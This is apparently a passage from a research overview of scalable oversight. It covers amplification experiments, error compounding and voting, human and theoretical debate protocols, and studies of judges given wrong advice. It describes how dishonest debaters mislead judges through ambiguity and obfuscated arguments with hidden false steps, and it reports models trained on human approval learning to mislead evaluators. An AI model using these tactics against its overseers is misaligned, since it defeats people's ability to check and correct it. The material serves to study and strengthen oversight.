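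Wentworth answered that the people at the top would still need to know which errors to look for, because they could not tell from watching the group that it was overlooking a question unless they already knew the question. The other user thought that a good team would probably notice what it needed to, and that if designers could list every requirement in advance, they probably wouldn't need humans in the system. This is a reasonable defence of a capable human H, but not of a lookup table, because the people writing it have to settle every response in advance. The user was also less confident about iterated amplification than about HCH, because a real training process would not have the resources for such elaborate structures.

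### What people do with one piece of a task

Dai hoped that Ought, a research organisation, would investigate some of these questions by experiment. Ought studied whether groups of people can do complex thinking when each person has very little context. Ought (2020) created short, structured arguments for true and false claims about film reviews. Each participant saw one step of an argument, without the review or the other steps, and the researchers used these separate judgements to try to tell valid arguments from invalid ones. Because some of the claims were false, the experiment also tested overseers who were given flawed help.

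At depth 0, where there was no argument to break down, the evaluations separated true claims from false ones no better than chance, as one would expect of people who had not read the review. With one or two levels of argument beneath the claim, the evaluations did better than chance across a range of settings, because evaluators identified implausible steps in the arguments for false claims. People can therefore catch some bad arguments without seeing the whole argument, though Ought claimed this only for some arguments and described its analysis as exploratory and methodologically limited.

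Owain Evans noted in his forum post announcing the results that the experiments involved no machine learning. No model had been trained over thousands of rounds to find the false steps that participants tend to accept, so the results are weak evidence about judge hacking.

In the game of relay programming, a game master picks a hard programming problem, and each member of a team may work on it for only ten minutes before handing over to the next. The inventor's example was to find the smallest cube whose digits have exactly five arrangements that are also cubes. He did not know how to solve it and expected to make little progress in ten minutes, but he was 75% confident that he could solve it alone in five hours. The game tests whether thirty people with ten minutes each can match one person with five hours.

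One participant found that his progress depended heavily on the notes left by earlier players. Sometimes he could quickly understand the problem and follow the solution so far. At other times he opened a ten-page document listing everything people had tried, with no clear next step, and in a few cases he spent the whole ten minutes reading the problem and the earlier attempts. He made the most progress when someone had left a well-defined task, such as writing a fast test for prime numbers. This is one person's recollection and gives no success rate, but it fits Wentworth's claim that good ways to divide a problem are scarce.

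The participants in both tests were much closer to Saunders's ordinary workers than to a lookup table. They read full sentences and were free to use common sense. Complete failure would therefore have been evidence against low-bandwidth overseers too, but their partial success is only weak evidence that anyone could divide the same tasks into pieces of ten words.

### When to use the table model

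The lookup table is the right model for asking whether an attack on a low-bandwidth overseer exists, because an attack corresponds to a bad entry in the table. The model also suits systematic error, because every copy has the same bad entries. A worst-case analysis should assume that errors are shared in this way.

Proofs need a similar simplification, because nobody has a mathematical description of a person. When Irving and colleagues proved what debate could achieve with perfect play, they treated the judge as a fixed procedure. In a toy system whose overseer is an algorithm, this is not a simplification.

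Imagining a lookup table also gives a more accurate idea of a low-bandwidth group than imagining a sensible person at a desk. Dai pointed out that the copies in the early rounds would have very alien thought processes, without human common sense or a normal understanding of language. He wished Christiano had published a warning in big letters telling readers to "throw out all your old intuitions".

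A lookup table is a poor model of people who read whole arguments. A judge who has caught Bob lying about passports will probably trust his next claim less, even if it is about hotels, but a table whose only input is the hotel claim will give the same response as before. People also get tired, learn during a session, and sometimes recognise a trick they have never seen before, so they may do better or worse than a table made from their earlier responses. Researchers have to show human judges flawed arguments to measure how often the judges accept them.

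## A toy system in which the overseer is an algorithm

When Christiano and colleagues first tested iterated amplification in 2018, they used a short program, H, as the overseer. H followed fixed rules for splitting a question and combining the answers. This setup is useful for studying failure because experimenters know the right answer to every question and can make the overseer fail as often as they like. Christiano and colleagues ran H without faults, but Richard Möhn, a software developer, later tried to add some.

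### The 2018 experiment

One of the five tasks Christiano and colleagues used can be pictured as a hall with 64 numbered seats. A list, called a permutation, tells each person which seat to move to when a bell rings, and never sends two people to the same seat. To find where the person in seat 5 will be after 40 bells, the overseer, H, asks the assistant, X, where 20 bells would take them. If X answers seat 17, H asks where 20 bells would take someone in seat 17, and returns the reply. For an odd number of bells, H also looks up one more move on the list.

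| Task | What X has to work out | Calls to H |
|---|---|---|
| Permutation powering | Where an item ends up after as many as 63 moves | 7,000 |
| Expression evaluation | The value of one variable, given 64 definitions that refer to one another | 6,000 |
| Union find | The label on the group of linked points that contains a given point | 20,000 |
| Shortest path | The distance between two points in a network of 64 points and 128 one-way links | 24,000 |
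| Wildcard search | The sum of a function over every input that fits a pattern | 10,000 |

X had access to the whole list, but H could only ask X subquestions and look up single facts, such as where someone in seat 5 would move after one bell. The lookups were always correct.

Four processes ran at the same time. The first recorded the decisions H made while answering sample questions with X's help, and the second used these records to train H′, the model that predicts H's decisions. The third answered many more questions with H′ in H's place, and the fourth trained X on those answers.

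H can answer questions about two or three bells using only lookups, so X learned those answers first. H could then use X's answers to handle four to seven bells, and so on up to 63. The experimenters started with 8 seats and added more whenever X matched at least 85% of its training targets. H′ and X produced those targets together, so nobody had to give X the true answers.

X learned all five tasks, at worst modestly more slowly than a model trained on the right answers, and used about twice as much computation per question. The comparison model needed tens of millions of right answers, while amplification called H at most 24,000 times, according to the table. If H were a person, that would save a lot of human work, though Christiano and colleagues expected realistic tasks to need many more calls.

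### What H does with a wrong answer

Suppose X answers that 20 bells take someone from seat 5 to seat 18, when the right answer is seat 17. H can't detect the error, so it asks about seat 18 next. Even if X answers that question correctly, the final answer will be wrong, because people who start in different seats never end up in the same one. The final answer would be right only if another mistake happened to cancel the first.

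H did more checking in the shortest-path task. To find the distance from one point to another, it asked X for the first point along the route and checked that a link led there. If there was no link, H answered "?", as it did in any task when the subanswers were inconsistent or inconclusive. When H had to choose the first point itself, it compared X's suggestion with either a second suggestion from X or a random neighbour. It rejected any point without a direct link, and if both had one, it asked X for their distances to the destination and kept the closer point. These checks catch an impossible first step, but they can miss a possible one that makes the route longer than necessary, because the distances also come from X.

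For permutation powering, Christiano and colleagues measured accuracy at each level of difficulty. X was always less accurate than the combination of H′ and X that it was learning to imitate. That combination was slightly less accurate at each level than X was one level below, because each answer depended on several easier answers all being right. Both amplification and distillation therefore lost a little accuracy, even though H followed a correct procedure.

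### How errors compound

If H answered a question about 32 to 63 bells by following every subquestion to the bottom, it would have to combine answers 31 times: once for the whole question, twice for the halves, four times for the quarters, and so on, down to sixteen times for the questions about two or three bells. For 128 to 255 bells, the tree would have two more levels, and H would have to combine answers 127 times.

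If each of the 127 steps has a 1% chance of going wrong and any error spoils the result, the chance of a correct answer is 0.99¹²⁷, or about 28%.

A majority vote among three independent attempts at each step would reduce the 1% error rate, as before, to

3 × 0.01² × 0.99 + 0.01³ ≈ 0.0298%.

The chance that all 127 votes are right is then about 96%, but the system needs 381 attempts instead of 127. This works only if the system votes at every step. If it ran the whole tree three times and compared only the final answers, the chance that at least two runs were right would be about 19%, lower than the 28% for a single run.

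Voting would not help if the same 1% of subquestions failed every time, just as it does not help against an attack that corrupts every copy of the overseer. Even with voting, a tree whose 127 steps were a random sample of subquestions would have only a 28% chance of avoiding all the ones that fail.

The 96% figure also depends on the assumptions that every step is equally hard, that the vote count never fails, and that correct attempts give the same answer. The assumption that any error spoils the result fits the seats well but is too pessimistic for a task like shortest path, where H can reject some bad answers.

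### Reliability amplification

Many questions have no single right answer for a majority to agree on, so Christiano's 2016 scheme for reliability amplification included a discussion before the vote. Three agents talk, each proposes an action, and each then votes for every proposal it approves of. The group picks at random among the proposals with the most votes. If each agent has a small chance ε of behaving badly, the probability that at least two do is about 3ε². When only one behaves badly, the scheme works only if the other two are better than chance at recognising a good proposal.

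Christiano described a case where this is impossible. There are 99 good answers and one bad one, and each agent picks one at random. If the agents with good answers cannot recognise one another's as good, no vote can reduce the 1% chance of a bad result. Tasks with several stages are also harder. Three agents may suggest three different first moves, each part of a plan that only its author understands, so choosing a move makes the group depend on its author. Christiano thought the agents would have to agree on a shared plan, so that the others could continue if one failed. He also said that the scheme would fail if the bad agent was much cleverer than the others.

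Voting has to remove more errors than amplification adds. Suppose that one round of amplification multiplies the failure rate by ten, because ten decisions go into each answer, and that a vote among three then reduces a rate of ε to 3ε². An initial failure rate of 1% would rise to 10% and fall only to about 3%, so each round would make the system less reliable. An initial rate of 0.1% would rise to 1% and then fall to 0.03%. With these numbers, the system improves only if its initial failure rate is below about 0.3%.

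Christiano thought an explicit step of this kind was necessary if models learn by imitation. Reinforcement learning, which trains a model to maximise a reward, might already do some of what this step does. If rewards range from 0 to 1 and the overseer gives the wrong reward 1% of the time, the average reward for an action changes by at most 0.01, so a model that maximises the average should still avoid very bad actions.

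### The Farlamp project

To test this, Möhn proposed in *Announcing the Farlamp project* to adapt the 2018 code to reinforcement learning, make the overseer fail, and measure how often the whole system failed as a result. (Farlamp is short for "failures in RL-based amplification".) He hoped to learn when amplification and distillation raise or lower the failure rate, and so whether iterated amplification needs a separate reliability step. Christiano funded the work.

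Möhn's first experiments used tiny models and easy tasks so that he could run them on his own computer and find mistakes quickly. In *Training a tiny SupAmp model on easy tasks*, he called it encouraging that the trained model, X, became more reliable than its overseer, by which he meant the combination of H′ and X that produced its training targets. ("SupAmp" was his name for the 2018 system, which used supervised learning.)

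In the 2018 experiment, X had always been less accurate than that combination. The most likely explanation for the difference is that training averages out random faults. Suppose the overseer gives the wrong seat one time in ten, with its errors spread evenly over the other 63 seats. The right seat is then the target 90% of the time, and each wrong seat only about 0.16% of the time, so a model that learns to give the most likely answer will almost always be right. In 2018, H had no faults to average out, and many of the errors in the targets probably came from X itself.

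If this explanation is right, distillation would by itself provide some reliability amplification, but only against random error. If the overseer always gave the same wrong answer to a certain kind of question, that answer would be the most likely one, and X would learn it.

Möhn wrote that the experiments yielded few insights. His other results either confirmed that he understood the code and how the model learned, or were useless because of his mistakes and misunderstandings. He still thought it was worth finding those mistakes before running more expensive experiments. His models learned by imitation, so the experiments do not test Christiano's suggestion about reinforcement learning.

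Christiano's funding covered nine months between January 2019 and January 2020. Möhn then applied to two other funds, but both rejected him, and in March 2020 he announced that he was giving up alignment research. In *I'm leaving AI alignment* (2020), he wrote that his results "weren't obviously good enough" to persuade Christiano to continue. He thought he would have produced results much faster if he had spent 2016 to 2018 learning the basics of machine learning.

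### A million steps with a language model

By 2025, researchers could try voting at every step with ordinary language models. In *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025) used the Towers of Hanoi puzzle. The player moves a stack of disks from one of three pegs to another, one disk at a time, never putting a larger disk on a smaller one. Twenty disks take 2²⁰ − 1 moves, or 1,048,575. In earlier tests, models that tried to write out the whole solution went wrong within a few hundred moves.

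Meyerson and colleagues instead used a separate call to GPT-4.1 mini, a small OpenAI model, for each attempt at a move. Each call received the rules, a procedure for choosing the next move, the previous move and the current position, and returned a move and the resulting position. For each step, the software collected answers until one was k votes ahead of every other, then passed that answer on to the next step.

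The chance that the right answer wins is easiest to work out when there is only one wrong answer to compete with. Let p be the chance that a vote is right. Take any sequence of votes in which the right answer wins by k, and swap every right vote with a wrong one. The result is a sequence in which the wrong answer wins by k, and it is less probable by a factor of ((1 − p)/p)ᵏ. Since this holds for every such sequence, the right answer wins with probability

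1 / (1 + ((1 − p)/p)ᵏ).

If the model errs once in a thousand votes, it has practically no chance of completing the puzzle without voting. Requiring a lead of two votes raises the chance to about 35%, and requiring a lead of three raises it to about 99.9%. The number of votes needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps. Meyerson and colleagues required a lead of three, and the system completed the puzzle without an error.

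This calculation assumes that errors are independent and that p is the same at every step. Before the full run, Meyerson and colleagues tested the model twice on 10,000 random steps and found no step that it got wrong both times. This is fairly weak evidence for a task a hundred times as long. If one step in 100,000 failed every time, a sample of 10,000 would have about a 90% chance of missing them all, but the full puzzle would contain about ten such steps.

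The full run did show shared errors. If errors had been independent, the first two votes would both have been wrong on one or two steps at most. They were both wrong on far more steps when the software accepted long answers and repaired badly formatted ones. Answers longer than about 700 tokens (the short pieces of text that language models read and write) were wrong around 10% of the time, compared with roughly 0.1% for shorter ones. Meyerson and colleagues therefore discarded any answer that was too long or badly formatted and asked again, which removed some of the shared errors.

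One step still took 18 votes. The prompt listed the disks on each peg from bottom to top, but in both sample wrong answers for this step, the model read one peg from the wrong end, mistaking disk 14, at the bottom, for the top disk. It then moved disk 13 onto that peg. The two answers recorded the resulting position differently, so the software counted them as different answers. The right answer may have won partly because the wrong votes were split.

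More voting would not help with a worse step of this kind, where the model gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. The right answer would have about a 23% chance of winning if the required lead were three votes, and less than 2% if it were ten. One such step would be enough to ruin the whole solution. Meyerson and colleagues suggest rewording the prompt between attempts, or using different models. Using different models may help less than hoped, since *Great Models Think Alike and This Undermines AI Oversight* reports that more capable models make more similar mistakes.

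The puzzle also came with a procedure that made each move easy to work out, so the model never had to decide how to divide the problem. In a preliminary experiment on multiplication, Meyerson and colleagues had the model choose the divisions itself. In some calls the model proposed ways to split a problem into two simpler ones, and in others it voted on the proposals and on the combined answers. As the researchers required more votes, the success rate rose to 100% for pairs of five-digit numbers and 95% for pairs of six-digit numbers. This is closer to amplification, though multiplication still has a single right answer that different attempts can agree on.

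Meyerson and colleagues did not train the model on the answers that won the votes, so their experiment does not test distillation.

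## Human debates in which flawed arguments hid their flaw

In the second half of 2019, a team at OpenAI ran debates with a person as the overseer, called the judge. Two other people argued in front of the judge, and one of them had to defend a wrong answer. In the toy system, by contrast, the overseer was an algorithm that nobody was trying to mislead. Barnes, Christiano and colleagues, in *Writeup*, compared the problem to hiring a physicist whose pay depends on how good the answers look to a layperson. The physicist can get away with being lazy or wrong, and so can a model that learns from a layperson's ratings. If the team could find rules that rewarded human experts for honesty, similar rules might work for AI systems that know more than their overseers.

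### Who debated and who judged

The questions came from *Thinking Physics*, a book of short problems that need careful thought but little calculation. In one, the reader must work out what happens to the water level when a floating ice cube with a large air bubble inside it melts. The team preferred questions that its debaters understood thoroughly and judges found very confusing.

At first the debaters took turns writing up to 350 characters, and workers on Mechanical Turk read the transcripts. The workers rushed, so the team tried clever, motivated judges who could question the debaters and spent about an hour on each debate. The debates still didn't work reliably. The team then stopped looking for small improvements over a baseline and aimed for a judge with ten minutes to pick the right answer more than 90% of the time.

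Team members and contractors did most of the debating. They looked for dishonest tactics that worked, then changed the rules to stop them. When the team later recruited judges online, it accepted only people who got all five questions right on a critical reasoning test and missed at least one easy physics question. This kept out careless readers and people who knew too much physics. The project's main evidence is a collection of tactics that worked on capable people, which gives little indication of how often those tactics would work.

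### The tactics and the rules that answered them

In free-text debates, the dishonest debater could avoid the question. When an honest debater asked whether the water level would still stay the same if an iceberg's density varied, the opponent asked what "varying" meant and added a new question. Judges found it hard to track which points were still open. A dishonest debater could also frame the problem misleadingly and then make only true claims within that framing.

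The team responded with a fixed structure. Each debater supported an answer with two to four short claims, and the opponent could object to any of them. One disputed objection became the subject of the next round, and this repeated until the judge had only a narrow point to decide. Both debaters wrote at the same time, so neither gained from having the last word. The judge was to assume that at least one debater was perfectly honest, and so to look for a lie instead of weighing two whole arguments.

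This structure made ambiguity more useful to the dishonest debater, who had only 250 characters for an argument and could later choose what it had meant. One debater argued that when the air escapes from an iceberg, the iceberg's displacement increases, so the water spills over. If "the iceberg" means only the ice, its displacement increases, but the total does not, because the air no longer takes up room under the water. If it means the ice and the air together, an increase would make the water spill over, but none occurs. The debater used whichever meaning supported the claim being challenged. Honest debaters had little room to explain this, and judges did not reliably follow when they did.

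The team responded by adding cross-examination. The rules save a copy of the debater each time it makes a statement, and the opponent can later ask that copy what the statement meant. The copy doesn't know which claim the opponent has since attacked. If it gives the same meaning every time, the honest debater attacks whichever claim is false under that meaning. If its answers vary, the honest debater quotes them to the judge.

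People cannot be copied, so human debaters approximated this. If an answer surprised the opponent, the debaters went back to the round where the phrase first appeared, settled its meaning and replayed the debate from there. This required some good faith, since a losing debater could keep going back indefinitely. The team also devised a version in which a teammate who had seen only the earlier rounds answered the question.

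Barnes and Christiano, in *Debate update*, which they published in December 2020, list further problems and the rules they adopted.

| Problem | Rule |
|---|---|
| True claims together suggest something false | The debaters may also dispute which answer the claims support |
| A debater keeps returning to the same question so that the debate never ends | Choosing the next topic costs part of a debater's score |
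| A debater overstates the probability of a claim | The score depends on how accurate the stated probabilities are |
| The honest debater knows that one of two claims is false, but not which | The probability of one claim may depend on whether the other is true |

Without the rule about probabilities, a scoring system that seems reasonable can easily reward dishonesty. Suppose a claim has a 98% chance of being true, and the honest debater says 98% while the dishonest one says 99.99%. If the judge prefers whichever debater gave the higher probability to the actual outcome, the dishonest debater wins 98% of the time. Under the new rule, that debater gains a little in those cases but loses so much in the other 2% that exaggerating lowers their average score.

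### One false step in a thousand

Barnes once played both sides of a debate about which of two pipes would squirt water further. She believed that, without friction, they had to squirt equally far, because otherwise someone could build a perpetual-motion machine. As the dishonest debater, she used Bernoulli's principle, which relates a fluid's pressure to its speed, to argue that one pipe would squirt further. As the honest debater, she was fairly sure this was wrong but could not find the mistake.

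Barnes and Christiano came to see this as a general problem, which they called obfuscated arguments. The dishonest debater gives a long argument with very few false steps, and neither debater knows where those steps are. As far as Barnes and Christiano could tell, a debater could build such an argument for every physics question they had been studying.

Arithmetic provides a cleaner example. Suppose Bob claims that a large number is prime. Alice has run a quick test that shows it is not prime but does not reveal its factors. The smallest factor must be one of 1,024 equally likely candidates, and Alice has no time to try them all. Bob says there is no factor in the lower half of the list and none in the upper half. One of these claims is false, but Alice can only guess which. Bob divides whichever half she challenges in the same way, and after ten rounds a single candidate remains, which the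 judge tests by division. The probability that Alice guessed right every time is 1/1,024. If she guessed wrong even once, the judge correctly finds that this candidate is not a factor, and Bob wins.

A sensible judge might notice that one correct step proves very little. Suppose that half of the numbers that come up in such debates really are prime, in which case every step of the argument is true. A false argument passes a single check with probability 1,023/1,024, so after one successful check the judge should be

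1 / (1 + 1,023/1,024) ≈ 50.02%

sure that the number is prime. After 100 different candidates, chosen at random, have all passed, the figure rises only to 52.6%. The judge would need to see 911 of them pass to be 90% sure. So a judge who must decide after one check will do no better than a coin toss, and one who follows the rule that an unrefuted argument stands will almost always side with Bob when he is wrong.

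Barnes and Christiano doubted that factoring itself would defeat debate, because Alice might persuade the judge that a mistake in the proof behind her quick test would be much easier to find. But Bob can make a similar argument for any false statement F. He picks a statement A that seems equally likely to be true or false, and claims that A is true and that A implies F. If A is true, it cannot imply something false, so the second claim is wrong. If A is false, the first claim is wrong, and the second is true because in formal logic a false statement implies everything. Bob can divide each claim again in much the same way, always leaving exactly one false step.

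The physics arguments looked less contrived, and honest arguments could look much like them. Two honest arguments that Barnes and Christiano mapped each had about 30 claims when less than half of the argument was written out. A judge often needed to be at least 99% confident to side with the honest debater on the final points, which Barnes and Christiano thought was probably unreasonable. A reader asked whether other experts had tried to find the flaws in the dishonest arguments, and the answer was "not systematically", so some of these flaws may be easier to find than the team believed.

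### The judge, the debaters or the rules

The judge in the factoring debate makes no mistake about the step in front of them. A lookup table with no wrong entries or a vote among a thousand judges would give the same answer. Better judgement could at most make the judge less certain. In the earlier cases of systematic errors and attacks, by contrast, the overseer had to give at least one bad reply.

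The rules are part of the problem, because they count Alice's failure to find a flaw as evidence that there isn't one. But the opposite rule would let Bob defeat any long honest argument by saying that it probably contains a mistake somewhere. Cross-examination doesn't help either, because it exposes what a debater is hiding, and Bob doesn't know where the false step in his own argument is.

The main failure is therefore that the debaters cannot find the flaw. The original theory avoided this by assuming that debaters had unlimited computing power. Real debaters often know that a conclusion is false for reasons mostly unrelated to the argument they are attacking, as Barnes did with the pipes. One reader suggested that the honest debater should start a new debate about whether the opponent's argument was of this kind. The reply was that an expert may only have done many physics problems and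 feel that this approach is messy, which is hard to justify to a layperson step by step.

Amplification has the same weakness, although it has no opponent to exploit it. In the discussion of *Debate update*, one of the project's researchers described the equivalent in amplification as a breakdown that includes questions the model doesn't know how to answer. The overseer cannot always tell such a breakdown from a good one without working through the whole tree. For example, if the assistant says that each half of the list probably contains no factor, an overseer who combines these answers may conclude that the number is prime.

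### Writing out the whole argument

*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2024) removed the assumption that the honest debater has unlimited computing power. If solving a problem takes T steps, the honest debater in its protocols needs time proportional to about T log T. The number of human judgements stays constant however large T is, and the guarantee holds even if the dishonest debater has unlimited computing power.

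The drawback is that a debater must be able to write out the argument in full, in steps that a careful person could check. The opponent can then point to a bad step, and the judge needs to examine only that one. In the factoring example, Bob would have to write out all 1,024 divisions. Checking each division would take Alice about as much work as writing it took Bob, so she would find the false one. For the numbers that protect encrypted messages, there would be more divisions than Bob could ever write out.

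Brown-Cohen and colleagues give the example of a model drafting a legal contract, where a misplaced comma can cost millions. A trainer could reward the model after showing a person only a few sentences, however long the contract is. But the model must be able to explain its reasons for every passage to a person, at whatever length that takes.

*Debate update* pointed out that experts can be justifiably confident in far more answers than they can prove to a layperson. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* later explained that an argument that is short in terms an AI system can judge may be far too long to produce in terms a human can judge. Debaters would then have to explore the long version selectively, one branch at a time, which makes obfuscated arguments possible again.

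### Prover–estimator debate

Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, kept the branching but no longer required the honest side to find the flaw. One AI system, the prover, gives an answer and defends it. The other, the estimator, only assigns a probability to each claim.

1. The prover answers yes or no, and the estimator gives the probability that the answer is yes. The prover earns a small reward if a random draw with that probability agrees with its answer.
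2. The prover divides the current claim into subclaims. The estimator gives probabilities for all the possible combinations of true and false subclaims.
3. The prover says whether the estimator's earlier probability for the current claim was too high, too low or about right. A random draw from the new probabilities then shows whether the claim would hold. The prover gains if the result differs from the earlier probability in the direction it named, and loses if it differs in the other direction.
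4. The prover picks one subclaim, and the process repeats with larger rewards.
5. At the last level a human judges the claim, and the human's verdict takes the place of the random draw.

Whatever the prover gains, the estimator loses.

Suppose the prover defends a false answer with a 100-step argument that has one wrong step, which neither system can identify. The prover first divides the answer into ten subclaims, all of which must be true for the answer to hold. The estimator gives the answer a probability of 0 and each subclaim a 90% chance of being true, because exactly one of them is false. (If it had treated the subclaims as independent, the chance that all ten were true would be 35%, and the prover could exploit the contradiction.) The prover then picks a subclaim and divides it into ten steps. The estimator gives each step a 99% chance of being true and all ten together a 90% chance,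 which matches its earlier estimate for the subclaim.

Finally, the prover picks a step for the human to judge, and says that 99% is too low. It gains 0.01 if the step is true and loses 0.99 if it is false. Since 99 steps in 100 are true, its average gain is

0.99 × 0.01 − 0.01 × 0.99 = 0.

The prover also earns nothing on average by saying that 99% is too high. The estimator has kept the prover's average gain at zero without finding the flaw, by reporting its uncertainty honestly.

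In a real argument, good probabilities are harder to work out. Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that the estimator can find them by repeatedly simulating the prover and adjusting its probabilities until the prover can't tell answers sampled from them apart from the true answers. This guarantee holds on average over many questions. The estimator's effort is comparable to the prover's only if each claim has few subclaims, because the bound on that effort includes a factor of 2³ᑫ for q subclaims, which is about a billion when q is 10.

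### Arguments that depend on every step

An honest prover also needs a stable argument to protect it from an estimator that lies. Stable roughly means that small doubts about the subclaims cannot add up to a large doubt about the main claim. If each subclaim has at most a probability ε of being wrong, the main claim must have at most a probability ρε of changing, for some fairly small number ρ. Brown-Cohen and colleagues give the example of claiming that most studies support a drug when two-thirds of them do. Overturning that majority means discrediting a sixth of all the studies, which is a quarter of those in favour, so ρ is 4. An argument that needs all ten of its subclaims has a ρ of 10, because a 10% doubt about each can make the main claim certainly false.

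Suppose the designers set ρ at 4, and the prover has a sound argument of 100 steps, all of which have to be true. A dishonest estimator can give the same numbers as before. The prover will gain only 0.01 when the human confirms a step to which the estimator gave 99%. If the prover had falsely answered no, it would have agreed with the estimator and earned this debate's initial reward of 1/4³, or about 0.016, and it could then have called every later estimate about right and lost nothing. Training would therefore favour the false answer.

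Setting ρ at 10 would fix this example by cutting the initial reward to 0.001. But with ten rounds of division instead of two, the initial reward would be one part in a hundred billion. To stop a dishonest prover from earning more than that, the estimator would need even more precise probabilities, which would enormously increase its work.

So when the only available arguments are unstable, the protocol rejects true and false ones alike. Brown-Cohen and colleagues describe this as a loss of usefulness and not of safety. An honest prover needs only one stable argument, even if many unstable ones exist. In their programming example, a prover could supply enough tests that its code would probably be correct even if a few of the tests proved little. (Their original preprint defined stability incorrectly, which left an error in the main theorem. A revised version from July 2026, with three additional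 authors, corrects it.)

Brown-Cohen and Irving (2025) explain in *Prover-Estimator Debate* that stable arguments exist whenever enough independent pieces of evidence support the truth. They do not know whether most questions have such arguments, or whether a human judge can tell if three pieces of evidence are independent.

Barnes admired the technical work but wrote in the comments that the protocol did not solve the examples from 2020. She had wanted a way to tell honest long arguments from obfuscated ones, and anyone could already avoid being fooled by ignoring every argument that might be obfuscated. She added that the stability condition excludes any proof that needs all its steps to be correct. Irving agreed that the result should not greatly change anyone's view of whether obfuscated arguments are a problem in practice. Barnes's criticism seems right for mathematics and much of physics,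 but the protocol does allow long arguments if their evidence overlaps enough.

Irving added that the debaters must be the same or similar models, so that the estimator has the same knowledge as the prover. A stronger prover might use arguments that the estimator cannot defend against. The proofs also assume the human's final answer is correct, so systematic biases in the judge would require other protection.

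### Random checks and a lower limit

Four of the researchers who worked on prover–estimator debate also found a much simpler protocol for stable arguments. In *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026), one debater, Alice, divides her claim into subclaims and says which are true. If the other debater, Bob, shows that her conclusion is too sensitive to errors, she loses at once. Otherwise he picks a subclaim at random, and they repeat the process with it until a human judges the last subclaim.

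Suppose Alice claims that most of 99 published papers support some statistical assumption, and says that 66 of them do. If fewer than half do, at least 17 of her 66 claims must be false, so checking one at random catches a false claim about a quarter of the time. If she says that only 50 papers support it, one false claim is enough to change the result, and Bob would catch it one time in 50. He can object that her conclusion is too sensitive to a single error without knowing which claims are false, as long as he understands how the conclusion depends on the papers.

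With ρ defined as before, Bob catches a false answer over d rounds with probability at least 1/ρᵈ, or 1/64 if ρ is 4 and there are three rounds. An honest Alice with a stable argument never loses, so one loss is enough to reject her answer. Running this three-round debate 293 times would catch a false answer with 99% probability, even though 99 subclaims per round lead to 970,299 possible endpoints.

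This protocol improves on the prover–estimator protocol because its guarantee holds for each question, not only on average, and Bob doesn't have to adapt his probabilities to a particular opponent. Honesty is also each debater's best strategy whatever the other does, and Li and colleagues expect this to make training more stable. But the protocol handles the same class of arguments as the earlier one, so it makes debate more dependable where stable arguments exist and doesn't help with the long proofs that worried Barnes.

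Li and colleagues also prove that no protocol can do much better if it learns about human judgement only by asking for verdicts. Such a protocol needs at least 0.8 × ρᵈ verdicts to get the right answer with 90% probability. In the factoring debate, ρ is 2 because each claim depends on two halves, and d is 10 because there are ten rounds, so ρᵈ is 1,024. The protocol would therefore need at least 820 human verdicts, nearly as many as checking the whole list.

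A better protocol would have to use information that this proof leaves out. Some of the strongest results about ordinary proofs rely on examining computer code, but Li and colleagues think it implausible that anyone could examine human judgement that way. They also ask whether a protocol could use Bob's ability to solve the same problems as Alice. Barnes similarly hoped that some protocol could recognise arguments in which the debaters would easily have found any flaw.

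## Human judges given wrong advice

Unlike the debates of 2019 and 2020, several later experiments measured how often judges accept wrong advice. They used questions with known answers and deliberately included some wrong advice.

### Stories that the judge could not read

Several of these experiments use hard reading-comprehension questions about long stories. The judge cannot read the whole story, and this restriction stands in for the knowledge gap between an overseer and a more capable AI system. In *Single-turn debate does not help humans answer hard reading-comprehension questions* (2022), Parrish and colleagues gave judges a short argument for each side, and in a follow-up they added a second turn. Neither version made the judges more accurate.

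*Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* describes longer debates between people, most of them university debaters. One debater defended the right answer and the other a wrong one. The judge saw only their arguments and the short quotations they chose from the story, but could ask questions and decide when to end the debate. In consultancy, a single adviser argued for one answer, which was right half of the time. Judges chose the right answer in 84% of the debates and 74% of the consultancies.

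The judges scored above the 50% they would have got by always believing the consultant, so they often noticed when a consultant was misleading them. When they didn't, the most common reason (52% of the errors) was that the consultant had obscured the relevant evidence. The consultant chose every quotation, and nobody else could show the judge the paragraph that contradicted the consultant. This differs from an obfuscated argument because here the consultant knew what was wrong with the answer.

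When GPT-4 did the arguing, debate was no better than consultancy, perhaps because GPT-4 was not yet good enough at deception or argument to make an opponent useful.

Training can produce misleading advisers without anyone assigning them a wrong answer. Wen and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, trained models on human approval and found that evaluators then accepted more of their wrong answers. (RLHF stands for reinforcement learning from human feedback.)

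### Advisers who are usually right

A consultant who is wrong half the time does not represent a modern AI system well, because people expect such a system to be right. If an adviser is right 95% of the time, a judge who accepts all the advice also scores 95% but catches none of the errors. In *Confirmation Bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026) asked whether human judges can do better than a judge who accepts everything.

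In 2022, Bowman and colleagues found that people who questioned a language model answered more accurately than unaided people or the model alone. Bowman's team thought careful questioning had helped. Recchia's team reanalysed 399 attempts at questions from MMLU, a test of factual knowledge. People who ended with the right answer had sent the model an average of 4.5 messages, compared with 5.6 for those who ended with a wrong one. People who sent no messages did best.

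This suggests a simpler strategy, in which people answer the questions they know and accept the model's answer to the rest. Suppose someone knows the answers to 30% of the questions, and the model is right 60% of the time whatever the question. Together they score

0.3 + 0.7 × 0.6 = 72%,

which is better than either alone. If the model is right 95% of the time, they score 96.5%, so the person adds only 1.5 points. In neither case does the person catch a mistake on a question they couldn't already answer. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, the longer version of the paper, conclude that Bowman's judges probably did well partly because they knew things that the model didn't, an advantage that shrinks as models improve.

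The evidence for this is only suggestive, because people probably also send more messages about harder questions, which would produce the same pattern without any deference. The strategy does not explain the other half of Bowman's result, in which people with a model's help also beat the model on questions about long stories. They had only five minutes and could not have known the answers beforehand.

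Recchia's team then chose questions on which prior knowledge would help very little. The subjects were contract law, the law of evidence, surgery and Lojban, an invented language. Each of 192 people answered four two-option questions, then questioned GPT-3.5 and answered them again. They knew that the model was usually right, and it had originally answered three of each person's four questions correctly. Their accuracy rose from 55% to 71%, but they would have scored 75% by accepting the model's original answers.

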